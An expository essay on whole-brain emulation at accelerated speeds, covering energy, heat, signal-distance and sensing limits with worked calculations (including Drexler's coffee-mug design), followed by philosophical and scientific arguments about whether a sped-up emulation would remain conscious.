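The standard source for N is Sandberg and Bostrom's report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which drew on a workshop of specialists. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the three levels of detail that participants found most plausible would need 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. The 2008 report's full range is 10^15 to 10^30, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the requirement radically uncertain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which counts the world's computing in "brain-equivalents", therefore treats the unit as a rough yardstick rather than the amount of computing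 that would reproduce a mind.

The spread comes partly from the choice of neuron model. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives about 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment in a model that follows the currents through a neuron's membrane, and 13 for a simpler model of spiking. Using the detailed model at each of 8 × 10^14 synapses would make N about 10^21, while the simpler one would lower it to about 10^19.

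The energy per operation also varies widely with the hardware and the type of operation. According to Sandberg, a good graphics processor of 2015 used about 40 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules) per floating-point operation. Current machine-learning chips need roughly one picojoule for a low-precision operation. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives about 10^-17 joules for a single switching event, but an arithmetic operation involves thousands of these events and also requires moving data along wires.

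The Landauer limit applies to each bit erased, and one arithmetic operation erases many. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* estimates that an operation erases at least as many bits as its digits of precision, so a 32-bit operation must dissipate at least about 10^-19 joules. The next table uses that figure and Freitas's estimate of 10^-16 joules per instruction for a rod-logic computer.

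| Power needed at k = 1 | N = 10^18 | N = 10^22 | N = 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chips, 10^-12 J | 1 MW | 10 GW | 10 TW |
| Rod logic as calculated, 10^-16 J | 100 W | 1 MW | 1 GW |
| Landauer limit, 32 bits per operation | 0.1 W | 1 kW | 1 MW |

All of these figures grow in proportion to k. If energy were the only limit, present chips using a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, could run the least detailed of these emulations at k = 1,000, but the middle one at only a tenth of biological speed.

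Estimates of how much power an artificial brain would need have misled people before. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer as capable as a human mind would use more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's total power consumption. Sandberg replied that assuming a number of operations and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". He calculated that Krauss's figure corresponds to 4 × 10^20 operations a second at 25 nanojoules each, the average for the world's computers at the time. At one picojoule each, the same operations would take 400 megawatts.

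The brain runs on about 20 watts, but how close this is to the Landauer limit depends on what counts as an operation. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10^18 floating-point operations a second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits. The minimum power is then 2.4 watts, close to the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication. But neurons do not perform 64-bit arithmetic, so this figure applies more to one way of simulating a brain than to the brain itself. Sandberg cites a study of simple model neurons that lose only about one bit of information per spike. At 10^11 spikes a second, the minimum would be 0.3 billionths of a watt. If this estimate is closer, a machine that physically imitates neurons could use far less energy than the brain does.

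### Why running slowly can save energy

In a conventional chip, the energy per operation stays roughly the same at any speed. A subjective second therefore takes about as much energy at k = 1,000 as at k = 1, but the faster machine has to supply that energy in a thousandth of the time.

Reversible logic is different because it avoids the fixed cost of erasure, and its remaining losses per operation grow in proportion to speed. If an operation costs b joules at k = 1, then on the same hardware it costs kb at higher speeds:

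Energy per subjective second = N × b × k

Power = N × b × k²

Running such a machine a thousand times faster would take a thousand times as much energy per subjective second and a million times as much power. With a fixed store of energy, an emulation could therefore have a thousand times as much subjective time at k = 1 as at k = 1,000.

But a real machine also leaks energy while idle. If the leak is w watts, a subjective second uses Nbk + w/k joules. The second term grows as the machine slows down, so energy use is lowest at k = √(w ÷ Nb) and rises at slower speeds. Better insulation and lower leakage would reduce the most efficient speed.

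Adding hardware is another way to save energy. If each processor in an emulation handles a tenth as many synapses, ten times as many processors can run at a tenth of the speed and keep k the same. Each operation then loses a tenth as much energy, and so does the whole machine. Frank's model of future computers includes this trade-off, along with leakage, cooling and the extra steps that reversible programs need. He projected that reversible computers might do about 1,000 times more work per dollar than conventional ones by the middle of this century. The projection assumes progress in devices that did not exist in 2003. The extra hardware also makes the machine larger, which lowers the maximum speed that the distance bound allows.

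### Heat and distance together

Heat limits how tightly a designer can pack a machine, and distance limits how far the machine can spread out. A solid cube with sides of length L has a surface of 6L². If cooling can remove q watts from each square metre, then

k × N × e ≤ 6 × L² × q

Combining this with the distance bound gives the highest possible k:

k = [(signal speed ÷ axon speed) × brain length × √(6q ÷ Ne)]^(2/3)

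Frank puts the limit of air cooling at about 100 watts per square centimetre. The following results are based on that limit and on electrical signals a million times faster than those in axons.

| Power at k = 1 | Highest k | Side of cube | Power at highest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 W (Landauer limit, N = 10^18) | 840,000 | 12 cm | 84 kW |
| 15 W (close to a living brain) | 160,000 | 63 cm | 2.4 MW |
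| 1 MW (present chips, N = 10^18) | 3,900 | 26 m | 3.9 GW |

Making the operations a thousand times more efficient raises k only tenfold, because k grows with the cube root of their energy efficiency. A k of one million would therefore be hard to reach in a machine cooled from the outside, even at the Landauer limit for ordinary arithmetic. Pumping coolant through the inside of the machine gives the heat much more surface to escape from.

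### Drexler's coffee mug

In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), Drexler relied on internal cooling to justify his estimate that an artificial brain could run a million times faster than a biological one. He compared synapses, which respond in thousandths of a second, with experimental switches that responded in 12 picoseconds, roughly a hundred million times faster. Electrical signals were only about a million times faster than nerve signals, so he used that smaller ratio, which is the limit that signal travel time sets for a machine the size of a brain. He also argued that the device would fit in a cubic centimetre, and that the shorter paths would let it run more than ten million times faster than a brain.

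His design combines fast electronic switches and wires with a mechanical computer at each of about 10^15 synapses. The switches carry the signals, and the computers adjust the switches as the emulated brain learns. This division of labour makes sense because, at k = 1,000,000, a gigahertz mechanical computer completes only one cycle per subjective millisecond. That is too slow to calculate the shape of a spike, but it allows a thousand cycles for a change that takes a subjective second.

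Drexler's volume estimate is too low. He allowed 0.0003 cubic micrometres for each computer, or 0.3 cubic centimetres for all of them, and the same again for memory. The rod-logic benchmark processor he later designed occupies 0.064 cubic micrometres, about 200 times as much. At that size, 10^15 of them would fill 64 cubic centimetres, a cube four centimetres on a side. By the distance bound, a machine of that size could still run about 2.5 million times faster than a brain, which is enough for the millionfold estimate but not for the figure of ten million.

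For the worked example, Drexler chose k = 1,000,000 and a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels lined with circuits. It would draw 15 megawatts, and three tons of water a minute would carry the heat away. Most of his figures are sound.

- Fifteen megawatts is a million times 15 watts, a little less than a living brain uses.
- Three metric tons a minute is 50 kilograms a second. Fifteen megawatts would warm that water by about 72 degrees, from room temperature to a little over 90 °C, which agrees with his description of it as boiling hot.
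- In ten seconds the machine uses 150 megajoules, or 1.7 kilowatt-days. Drexler wrote "almost two" and valued them at about a dollar. That implies electricity at 2.4 cents a kilowatt-hour, which was cheap even then.
- Ten clock seconds hold ten million subjective seconds, or about 350 eight-hour working days. This matches his claim of a year's engineering work every ten seconds.

Cooling the machine would be difficult but does not look impossible. It would give off 30 kilowatts in every 500 cubic centimetres, about the volume of a mug. To remove 100 watts per square centimetre, it would need 15 square metres of channel walls. If channels filled half the block, each would have to be about 70 micrometres wide, close to the width of a human hair. Water would flow through them at 20 metres a second, which would take a pressure of roughly 100 atmospheres and about half a megawatt of pumping. By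 comparison, less than a litre of blood a minute carries away the human brain's 20 watts, and it warms by under half a degree.

The weak point in Drexler's estimate is the power figure of 15 megawatts. He assumed that a device a million times faster than the brain would produce a million times as much heat, so each event would use as much energy as it does in the brain. Sandberg cites about 10^-14 joules for one synapse passing on a signal. At 10^18 operations per subjective second, 15 megawatts provides only 1.5 × 10^-17 joules for each operation, about 70,000 times less than present chips use. At 10^22 operations, it provides 1.5 × 10^-21 joules, less than the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. A machine that calculated every detail of the brain's chemistry could stay within 15 megawatts only by using reversible logic. Drexler's device avoids most of these calculations because its circuits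 behave like neurons, as do those in the accelerated chips from Heidelberg.

Drexler thought his assumption might even be pessimistic. Charging a wire a million times faster takes a million times the current, and resistive heating grows as the square of the current, so it would rise by a factor of 10^12. But copper conducts about 40 million times better than the inside of a neuron, which reduces the increase to a factor of 25,000, well below the millionfold he allowed. He also calculated that a tiny mechanical relay could switch for less than 100 electronvolts, whereas a neuron uses more than a billion each time it fires. These arguments are reasonable for the wires and switches but do not cover the mechanical computers. If all 10^15 of them matched the later benchmark design and ran continuously at a gigahertz, they would use 60 megawatts, four times the total power budget, so they would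 have to be idle most of the time.

### Seeing, acting and talking at high speed

A fast emulation connected to the ordinary world would have trouble seeing clearly. A camera forms an image by counting photons, and if it counts n of them on average, the random variation is about √n. Running k times faster leaves 1/k of the time for each exposure. The number of photons falls to n/k, and the noise as a share of the signal rises by a factor of √k. A rough formula for the information in one exposure of one pixel is

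bits = ½ log₂(1 + n ÷ k)

Suppose that a pixel collects 10,000 photons in a sixtieth of a second, and that the emulation wants 60 images per subjective second.

| k | Photons per exposure | Noise as a share of the signal | Bits per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32% | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000% | 0.007 |

At k = 1,000,000, a pixel would detect no light in about 99 of every 100 exposures. Raising k from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would give the emulation only about four times as much information per clock second, because the light carries no more. The emulation could use brighter lamps or a larger lens, or add many exposures together and accept a lower frame rate.

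Movement gets harder even more quickly. An arm that moves a distance d in a time t, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second, needs an acceleration of 4d/t². Making the same movement k times faster takes k² times the acceleration and k³ times the power. A hand that reaches 30 centimetres in 0.3 seconds accelerates at about 13 metres per second squared. At k = 1,000, it would accelerate at about 13 million metres per second squared and reach 2,000 metres per second halfway through. No ordinary robot arm could survive that acceleration. If an arm took one second to respond, an emulation running at k = 1,000,000 would wait more than a subjective week.

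Smaller bodies can move faster. Drexler points out that halving an arm's length also halves the time it needs to swing back and forth, if the stress on the material stays the same. To keep pace with an emulation at k = 1,000, a metre-long arm would have to shrink to a millimetre, and at k = 1,000,000 to a micrometre. He therefore thought that molecular machines, with arms that could make a million motions a second, would suit fast minds well. Engineers with fast minds and such small bodies could run experiments on small things almost as fast as they thought of them, but would still have to wait for a large bridge to bend or a crop to grow. A simulated body in a simulated world, like that of the Heidelberg bee, avoids the problem but requires more computing.

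Conversation would suffer from both distance and the slowness of other people. Someone who takes ten seconds to answer a question would keep an emulation waiting 2.8 hours at k = 1,000 and almost four months at k = 1,000,000. Two emulations running at the same speed could talk normally only if they were close together. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation. For a signal to travel to the other speaker and back within that much subjective time, the distance can be at most

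c × 0.2 seconds ÷ 2k = 30,000 kilometres ÷ k

At k = 1 this covers the whole Earth. At k = 1,000 it is 30 kilometres, and at k = 1,000,000 it is 30 metres. Light in an optical fibre takes about 56 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back, which would be nearly a minute at k = 1,000 and over 15 hours at k = 1,000,000.

Fast minds that wanted to work together would therefore have reason to share a building. Drexler, following the computer scientist John McCarthy, imagined a building with a large power plant and 10,000 such minds, each thinking at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. At 15 watts per mind for each unit of k, they would use at least 1.5 gigawatts. They could hold a normal conversation across three kilometres, but if somebody outside took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel to them like more than a day.

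## Whether a mind would stay conscious if it ran faster: the philosophical arguments

The philosophical argument that a sped-up brain emulation could have experiences has two steps. In the first, a surgeon replaces every neuron in a conscious brain with an artificial part that works at the same speed, and the person stays conscious. In the second, an engineer speeds up all the parts and their inputs by the same factor, and the person is still conscious. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first step. The second needs another premise, that experience does not depend on how many seconds the brain's processes take.

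### Replacing neurons at their own speed

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known argument for the first step in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Chalmers defends the principle that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organisation, described in fine enough detail. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules for how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs.

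Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of a conscious person would experience nothing. A surgeon could turn the person into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that takes in and gives out the same signals. Chalmers imagines the patient at a basketball game with a throbbing headache. Throughout the operation, the patient would talk about the game and the headache just as they would have without it, but by the end they would feel nothing.

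If replacing a patient's neurons one by one ended their experience, it would either vanish suddenly, when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade. Chalmers thinks a sudden loss very unlikely because no known fundamental law has a jump of that kind. If experience faded, at some stage the patient would report bright red uniforms but see only pale pink, and complain of a headache but feel only a twinge. The patient would reason as well as ever but be wrong about nearly everything they felt. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but their ability to form beliefs is impaired, and this patient's is not. Chalmers concludes that experience probably would not fade.

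The philosopher John Searle described a different halfway stage, in which the patient knows that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not have the new belief that he is going blind. The brain's processing is exactly what it would have been without the operation, so nothing in it could correspond to that belief or to the patient's horror at losing his sight.

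A second argument covers the possibility that the silicon copy has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. If the surgeon replaces the brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten replacements must change the experience enough to notice. The surgeon could install that tenth of the silicon as a backup, with a switch between it and the living tissue. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again to the patient, who would notice nothing even while paying full attention. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even harder to believe in than fading ones.

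He presents both arguments as reasons to find his principle plausible, not as proof. Performing the operation would not settle the matter, since a patient with the same functional organisation would report the same experiences whether or not they had any. Both arguments assume that a clear-headed person cannot be badly wrong about their own experience. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue can reply that this is true of living brains but not of partly artificial ones. That reply is consistent, but it implies that what people say about their experience matches what they feel only because of a lucky fact about biology.

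### Why a fast neuron would fail in a slow brain

The surgeon could not then replace the chips with faster ones, one at a time. In a hypothetical example, a neuron has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, each incoming spike raises its voltage by one unit, and it fires at five units. If spikes arrive a millisecond apart, the voltage passes five at the seventh spike. A replacement running a thousand times faster would have a time constant of 10 microseconds, so each unit of voltage would leak away almost completely before the next spike arrived, and the replacement would never fire. Other fast parts would fail by sending their signals too early. The patient would probably have a seizure or lose consciousness, but only because the brain had stopped working properly.

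Chalmers recognises that a circuit can't be expected to work when moved between a brain and a copy that runs much faster or slower. One can still imagine a brain with neurons as fast as a fast silicon brain's circuits, and swap circuits between those two. This comparison suggests that the material makes no difference at any given speed, but it does not show that a fast brain has the same experiences as a slow one.

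The chips in the first step can run fast internally as long as they deliver their outputs on time. A chip that needs only a microsecond to compute a millisecond of its neuron's activity would wait for the other 999 microseconds. By the end of the operation, the patient's brain would consist of fast parts that spend nearly all their time idle. The second step would remove the waiting from all of them at once and make the signals between them arrive correspondingly sooner.

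### Speeding up everything at once

A uniform speed-up has a simple mathematical form. Let x stand for the complete state of the brain and u for its inputs. If the brain changes according to

dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t))

then the fast version, y(t) = x(kt), changes according to

dy/dt = k × f(y(t), u(kt))

The fast brain passes through the same states in the same order, and every process takes 1/k of its former time. A thought that used to last twice as long as another still does. Because the input is u(kt), the inputs also have to speed up by a factor of k. A fast emulation looking at the ordinary world would receive different inputs from the original and soon be in different states, so the argument applies most directly to an emulation with a simulated body and surroundings, like the Heidelberg bee.

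Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts its causal topology. Moving a system, stretching it or replacing its parts with equivalents preserves this pattern, and he argues that these changes therefore preserve the mind. Speeding everything up by the same factor also preserves the pattern. But to claim that only the pattern matters is to assume that durations in seconds do not matter, so someone who doubts that preserving the pattern preserves the mind needs a further reason to accept it.

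### Could the number of seconds matter?

In the 1995 paper, Chalmers accepts that the dancing-qualia argument leaves open the possibility that a change of speed turns red experiences into blue ones. He calls this idea "quite arbitrary" because, on his view, experience doesn't depend on other physical details such as size, shape or material, so it would be odd for it to depend on speed. This objection is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that those other details don't matter. If consciousness depends on a particular physical process, as some theories of consciousness propose, that process may well have a natural timescale, as radioactive decay does.

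The fading argument can be adapted to speed. Raising k from 1 to 1,000,000 takes about 1,400 increases of 1% each. If there is experience at the start and none at the end, it must vanish at one of the increases or fade over many of them. A fading mind would think clearly and describe bright colours that it hardly saw, as in the replacement case. An opponent might say that speed is part of how a brain functions, so experience could fade as speed increases, as it does when people fall asleep. But a sleepy person loses the ability to tell similar colours apart, whereas the fast mind can still make all the same distinctions.

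We can construct a version of the dancing argument by imagining a dial that sets the speed of a finished emulation and its simulated world. Turning the dial from 1 to 1,000 would not change the course of the emulation's thoughts and memories, and any clock inside the simulation would speed up with everything else. If the emulation's red experiences turned blue, it could not notice. The first dancing argument is somewhat stronger because most of the brain stays unchanged in that case and could be expected to notice a difference in the rest.

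Evidence from real brains running at different speeds is better than either adaptation, but it covers only a narrow range. Warming nerve tissue by 10 °C typically speeds up its processes two to three times, so a fever of 2 °C might speed up parts of the brain by 15 to 25%, and people with such fevers usually stay conscious. In the online discussion *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) cites estimates by the theorist Jan Karbowski, based on glucose use, that neurons fire on average 6.18 times a second in mice and 1.68 times in humans. This 3.7-fold difference is larger, but a higher firing rate need not mean that the whole brain runs faster.

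A participant in the same discussion raised special relativity. A traveller's brain on a spacecraft moving at 99.5% of the speed of light would take ten seconds of Earth time to do one second's work, and the traveller would stay conscious and notice nothing odd. The traveller's clock would slow by the same factor, so the brain would run at its usual rate by that clock. An emulation at k = 1,000, however, is fast by a clock beside it, and relativity gives no reason to think that kind of speed is irrelevant to consciousness.

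### Order without duration

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. Its definition fixes the order of the steps but not how long each one takes. Some people therefore argue that if the mind is a computation, its speed should make no difference to the mind, because the same computation has taken place whether it finished in an hour or in decades.

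The philosopher Timothy van Gelder and the cognitive scientist Robert Port drew almost the opposite lesson. Mogensen reports that they argued cognition unfolds in real time, so an adequate theory has to describe how its processes unfold as well as which ones occur. Catching a ball, for example, depends on when each movement happens. They thought it futile to add timing to a model built without it, and favoured models in which quantities change continuously.

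Defenders of computational theories, among them Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini, replied that a modeller can add timing by specifying how long the brain takes to perform each operation, and then predict how long a whole task will take. Miłkowski (2011) makes a related point in *Beyond Formal Structure*, that the objection confuses a mathematical model of computation with the physical machines that carry out computations. A physical machine always takes some time to perform each step. Psychologists rely on this when they test computational theories against reaction times, for example by timing how quickly people can rotate an image in their minds.

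These replies are convincing, but they remove the main support for the simple argument for fast minds. If a theory of the mind has to include timing, then the fact that a faster mind runs the same computation doesn't settle whether speed matters. Mogensen therefore rejects the inference, saying that an account of the basis of consciousness that leaves out time is presumably incomplete.

Everything van Gelder and Port say about timing could be true of the ratios between durations, even if durations in seconds made no difference. The brain equation above contains time, as they would want, and still allows a uniform speed-up. An emulated person at k = 1,000 would take longer to rotate an image through a large angle than a small one, in the same proportion as before, and could catch a simulated ball.

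The overall speed would matter if experience mirrors what it represents, so that an experience of a one-second tone must itself last one second. Mogensen calls this view controversial. If it is correct, an emulation at k = 1,000 that thought it was hearing a one-second tone would really be experiencing a one-millisecond tone. The speed-up would change what the emulation experienced, but the emulation could still be conscious.

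### Living brains and physical time

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed the argument about time into an objection to the idea that computers could be conscious. He defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. He points out that only the order of steps matters in an algorithm, so a microsecond or a million years could pass between one step and the next. Brains are made of living cells, which have to keep regulating their chemistry to stay alive and cannot stop between steps and resume a year later. Seth suspects that conscious experience, which seems to flow continuously, is tied to physical time in the same way.

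A machine might fail to meet this standard by running in separate steps or at the wrong rate. Seth's criticism of algorithms mostly concerns the steps, and that criticism applies equally to digital simulations at k = 1 and k = 1,000. It does not obviously apply to the accelerated Heidelberg circuits, whose voltages change continuously and obey the same kind of equation as a neuron's membrane. Seth allows that neuromorphic and analogue systems might support consciousness. If one of them did at ordinary speed, his point about sequence would give no reason to think a faster one could not.

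If consciousness needs metabolism itself, very fast experience is probably impossible, because the chemistry of living cells cannot run a thousand times faster. But in that case the argument already fails at its first step, since the surgeon's patient would lose consciousness before anyone increased the speed.

Chalmers answers worries about continuity by arguing that a simulation with small enough steps can follow a continuous process as closely as anyone likes, and that the brain is too noisy for its proper functioning to depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. This is a good answer to somebody who doubts that a digital machine could behave like a brain, but a weaker one to Seth, who could accept that the behaviour would match and still deny that a series of steps has experiences. Harnad (2012) takes such a position in *The causal topography of cognition*, arguing that a computer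 can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. He adds that even if feeling does depend on physical dynamics, nobody can explain how or why those dynamics produce it.

A further, practical doubt is whether a digital simulation has the right causal structure. In Miłkowski's example, a laptop that imitates an old Macintosh has an extra layer of software and can break down in ways the Macintosh could not. Similarly, in the record run of the cortical model, a single processor core used shared circuits to handle about 13 neurons, whereas the neurons in a brain are physically separate. A Heidelberg-style machine, which has a circuit for each neuron, is closer to what the surgeon builds in the replacement argument.

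### Keeping pace with the world

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his essay "Fast Thinking" that speed is essential to intelligence. In his view, a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. He was answering Searle, who had said that a program could not produce a mind without the brain's special causal powers. Dennett suggested that one of the most important of these might be the power to control a body quickly enough, which a slow machine would lack even if it ran the right program.

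Harnad (2001) made a similar point in an online seminar discussion, *Re: Chalmers: Computational Foundation*. Another participant, Joe Hudson, had argued that if speed is relevant, cognition cannot be computation alone, because a computation is the same however fast a machine performs it. Harnad agreed but said this had no strong implications, since cognition could be "computation executed sufficiently quickly".

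Both remarks set a minimum speed but no maximum. An emulation at k = 1,000 would have more than enough time to think before a falling mug lands, but the world would barely seem to change. A person walking past at 1.4 metres per second would appear to move at 1.4 millimetres per second, and an emulated visual system tuned to ordinary movement might not register the motion. The emulation would need new senses or a world that ran as fast as it did.

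Dennett's minimum speed also depends on the environment. A slow emulation in an equally slow simulated world would keep up with everything that could harm it. His argument is therefore a good reason to judge a mind's intelligence in relation to its surroundings, but it does not show that a mind too slow to avoid a falling rock feels nothing. A person under heavy sedation, for example, may be helpless and still in pain.

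### One step a year

If overall speed makes no difference to consciousness, then neither does extreme slowness. A whole-brain emulation that used the cortical model's 0.1-millisecond steps and ran one step a year would take 10,000 years to simulate a second of brain activity. A headache lasting one subjective minute would last 600,000 years. A person could also do the calculations by hand. At one synapse update a second, and with the first section's figure of 10^17 updates for each second of brain activity, one subjective second would take more than three billion years.

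Chalmers accepts that a system of marks on paper could be conscious. He imagines tiny demons replacing a brain's neurons one by one and doing the same causal work. Neighbouring demons then combine their jobs, keeping written records, until a single demon maintains the whole system as marks on slips of paper. Any experiences would belong to the system of marks and rules, not to the demon that runs it.

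The replacement argument cannot establish the slow paper case without assuming that speed is irrelevant. A demon that replaces a single neuron can keep pace with the rest of the brain, but one that has replaced the whole brain would have to make 10^17 updates a second to match the brain's normal speed. At one update a second, k would be 10^-17. The later stages of replacement therefore need either an impossibly fast demon or an enormous slow-down.

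Many people find it unbelievable that such a process could feel anything. If they are right, the premise does not hold in general, and one argument for fast conscious minds fails. But the paper case differs from an ordinary brain in several ways besides speed. The marks do nothing between updates, they affect one another only through a demon who reads the rules, and the updates happen one after another instead of all at once. People may be reacting to any of these differences.

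A fairer test would slow every part of a brain equally, for instance by using physical neuron circuits with time constants a thousand times longer than a cell's. A participant in another seminar thread, *Re: Chalmers on Computation*, drew roughly this distinction. He thought that slowing the whole brain might preserve the timing relations between its neurons, but that interactions between slips of paper would still not mirror them. The slowed brain is easier to imagine as conscious than the pile of paper, which suggests that much of the intuition comes from something other than slowness.

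The remaining intuition may reflect the speed at which the person who has it thinks. To an observer at k = 1,000,000, a one-millisecond spike in a human brain would last about 17 minutes, and people would seem almost motionless. Such an observer might find it just as hard to believe that humans are conscious, even though they are.

Even if slow systems lack experience, that is not direct evidence that fast ones lack it too, because a minimum speed for consciousness does not imply a maximum. But anyone who accepts a minimum has accepted that absolute speed matters to consciousness, and can no longer dismiss a maximum as arbitrary.

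### The idle time between clock ticks

Raising the clock speed of a digital chip shortens the time its voltages hold steady, but not the time they take to settle. In the online discussion he started, Tomasik quotes a comparison of the clock to traffic lights, because the clock holds signals back and then lets them through together. After each tick, the new signals take a fixed time to settle, called the propagation delay, and the voltages then hold steady until the next tick. The following table assumes a delay of 0.2 nanoseconds.

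| Clock speed | Time between ticks | Switching | Idle | Share of time spent switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 1,000 ns | 0.2 ns | 999.8 ns | 0.02% |
| 1 GHz | 1 ns | 0.2 ns | 0.8 ns | 20% |
| 4 GHz | 0.25 ns | 0.2 ns | 0.05 ns | 80% |

Raising the clock rate from 1 megahertz to 4 gigahertz makes the emulation run 4,000 times faster, but each burst of switching is the same as before and takes just as long, so only the idle time shrinks. Anyone who thinks that an emulation is conscious at the lower speed and not at the higher one must therefore say that the idle time contributed to its consciousness. This is a strong argument for the second step, perhaps the strongest available, because the physical processes on this hardware do not speed up, and the argument therefore does not have to assume that their speed is irrelevant.

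This argument applies only up to 5 gigahertz. Above that speed the chip would have no idle time left, and going faster would require gates that switch more quickly. The argument also does not cover physical neuron circuits like the Heidelberg ones, which run continuously instead of in clock ticks and whose voltages change faster than a cell's. An argument about those circuits needs the full premise about timescales.

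While the voltages hold steady during the idle time, they still store the emulated brain's state, so an experience might continue unchanged until the next tick. Mogensen makes a similar suggestion about living brains, comparing consciousness to a liquid-crystal screen that holds each picture until the next one replaces it. If an emulation worked this way, a slower clock would stretch out each moment of experience. If experience occurs only during the switching, a slower clock would instead lengthen the unconscious time between moments.

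The emulation could not detect the difference in either case, because its next state depends on its present state and not on how long that state has lasted. Something similar happened when the model of the fly's brain on Intel's chips slowed from 18.6 times biological speed to about a sixth of biological speed as activity increased, and nothing in the model registered the change.

People survive gaps in consciousness. A patient under general anaesthetic may lose several hours and wake as the same person, with the next experience following directly on the last one before the operation. But gaps between clock ticks would fall inside a single experience, and anaesthesia provides no example of that. A pain that takes a tenth of a second to develop in the brain, for instance, would spread over 1,000 simulation steps of 0.1 milliseconds, with pauses between them.

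A closer case is a thought experiment in which every particle in a living brain, and in everything around it, stops for an hour after each millisecond and then continues exactly as before. The person would remember and report an ordinary day. Anyone who denied that they had experienced one would again have to accept that a clear-thinking person was wrong about their whole conscious life. Mogensen argues that an experience of something unbroken need not itself be unbroken, just as an experience of a round red patch is neither round nor red. He considers it conjecture that ordinary consciousness has such gaps.

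Real brains don't seem to pause like a clocked chip. Tomasik quotes a study that looked for a regular beat of about 10 cycles a second in 274 cells deep in the cerebellum of four monkeys and found none. The study covers only one region and one kind of rhythm, but neurons in general also keep accumulating and leaking charge between spikes. So there is no known case of a conscious system whose parts all stop and start together. If experience requires unbroken activity, a clocked emulation would have no experience at any speed, and slowing its clock would only lengthen the interruptions.

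## What theories of consciousness say about fast substrates

Philosophical arguments don't settle whether a mind's overall speed matters. Scientific theories of consciousness are more specific, because each attributes consciousness to a particular property of the brain. We can then check whether a copy of the brain running 1,000 times faster would keep that property, and whether the answer depends on the device it runs on.

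Suppose engineers ran the same brain model at k = 1,000 on a clocked digital chip, on analogue neuron circuits like those from Heidelberg, and on a rod-logic computer. Nobody has built any of these at the scale of a human brain, but signal delays would not rule out that speed, even for rod logic.

### Global workspace and recurrent processing

According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain process information unconsciously and at the same time. A small part of that information enters a workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available throughout the brain for speech, memory, planning and decisions. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the theory from an earlier proposal by Bernard Baars, holds that we experience this availability as being conscious of something.

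*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* gives three conditions for seeing something consciously. Neurons in the visual areas must represent it explicitly. Their activity must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a second network in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. The activity must then "ignite", meaning that signals passing back and forth between distant areas keep it going on their own.

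In people, the global workspace's broadcast takes a few hundred milliseconds. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* puts the start of this brain-wide broadcast at 200 to 280 milliseconds after a stimulus, and *Are we ever aware of concepts?* puts ignition at roughly 300 milliseconds. *Brain songs framework used for discovering the relevant timescale* found about 200 milliseconds to be the most informative timescale for whole-brain activity in humans, and linked that timescale to the workspace.

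These latencies look like facts about neurons rather than part of the requirement for consciousness. If they were part of it, a fast emulation could not be conscious. The conditions include a minimum duration but don't specify it in milliseconds, and a computer model shows how such a minimum can arise. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, a short stimulus to a simulated network produced only a brief pulse in the two areas nearest the input. When the stimulus lasted longer than a certain threshold, activity spread to the higher areas and persisted. In a network like this, the threshold depends on how quickly the neurons charge and leak and how long signals take to return. If all of these were 1,000 times faster, the threshold would be 1,000 times shorter, and ignition would come after about 0.3 milliseconds.

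If the long connections lagged behind, activity in one area might die away before any feedback arrived, and the machine might never ignite.

In a masking experiment, the experimenter flashes an image and then a second one, the mask. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* explains that people do not report seeing the first image unless the gap between the two exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 50 milliseconds for a person, it would be 50 microseconds for the emulation. An image masked too soon for a person to consciously see would last many subjective seconds for the emulation, provided its camera could keep up.

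According to recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones, whether or not the frontal cortex is involved. This happens before ignition, and researchers still disagree about which of the two marks the start of experience. The disagreement matters little for speed, because feedback can run a thousand times faster as easily as a broadcast can.

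Under global workspace theory, the choice of device makes little difference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that conventional systems could probably implement a workspace. A rod-logic computer could run the same program, so it would meet the same requirement.

This ease is also a reason for doubt, because the simulated network already ignited in 2005 and hardly anybody thinks it was conscious. Defenders can reply that a real workspace must broadcast to many specialised systems, but then they need to explain how many are enough.

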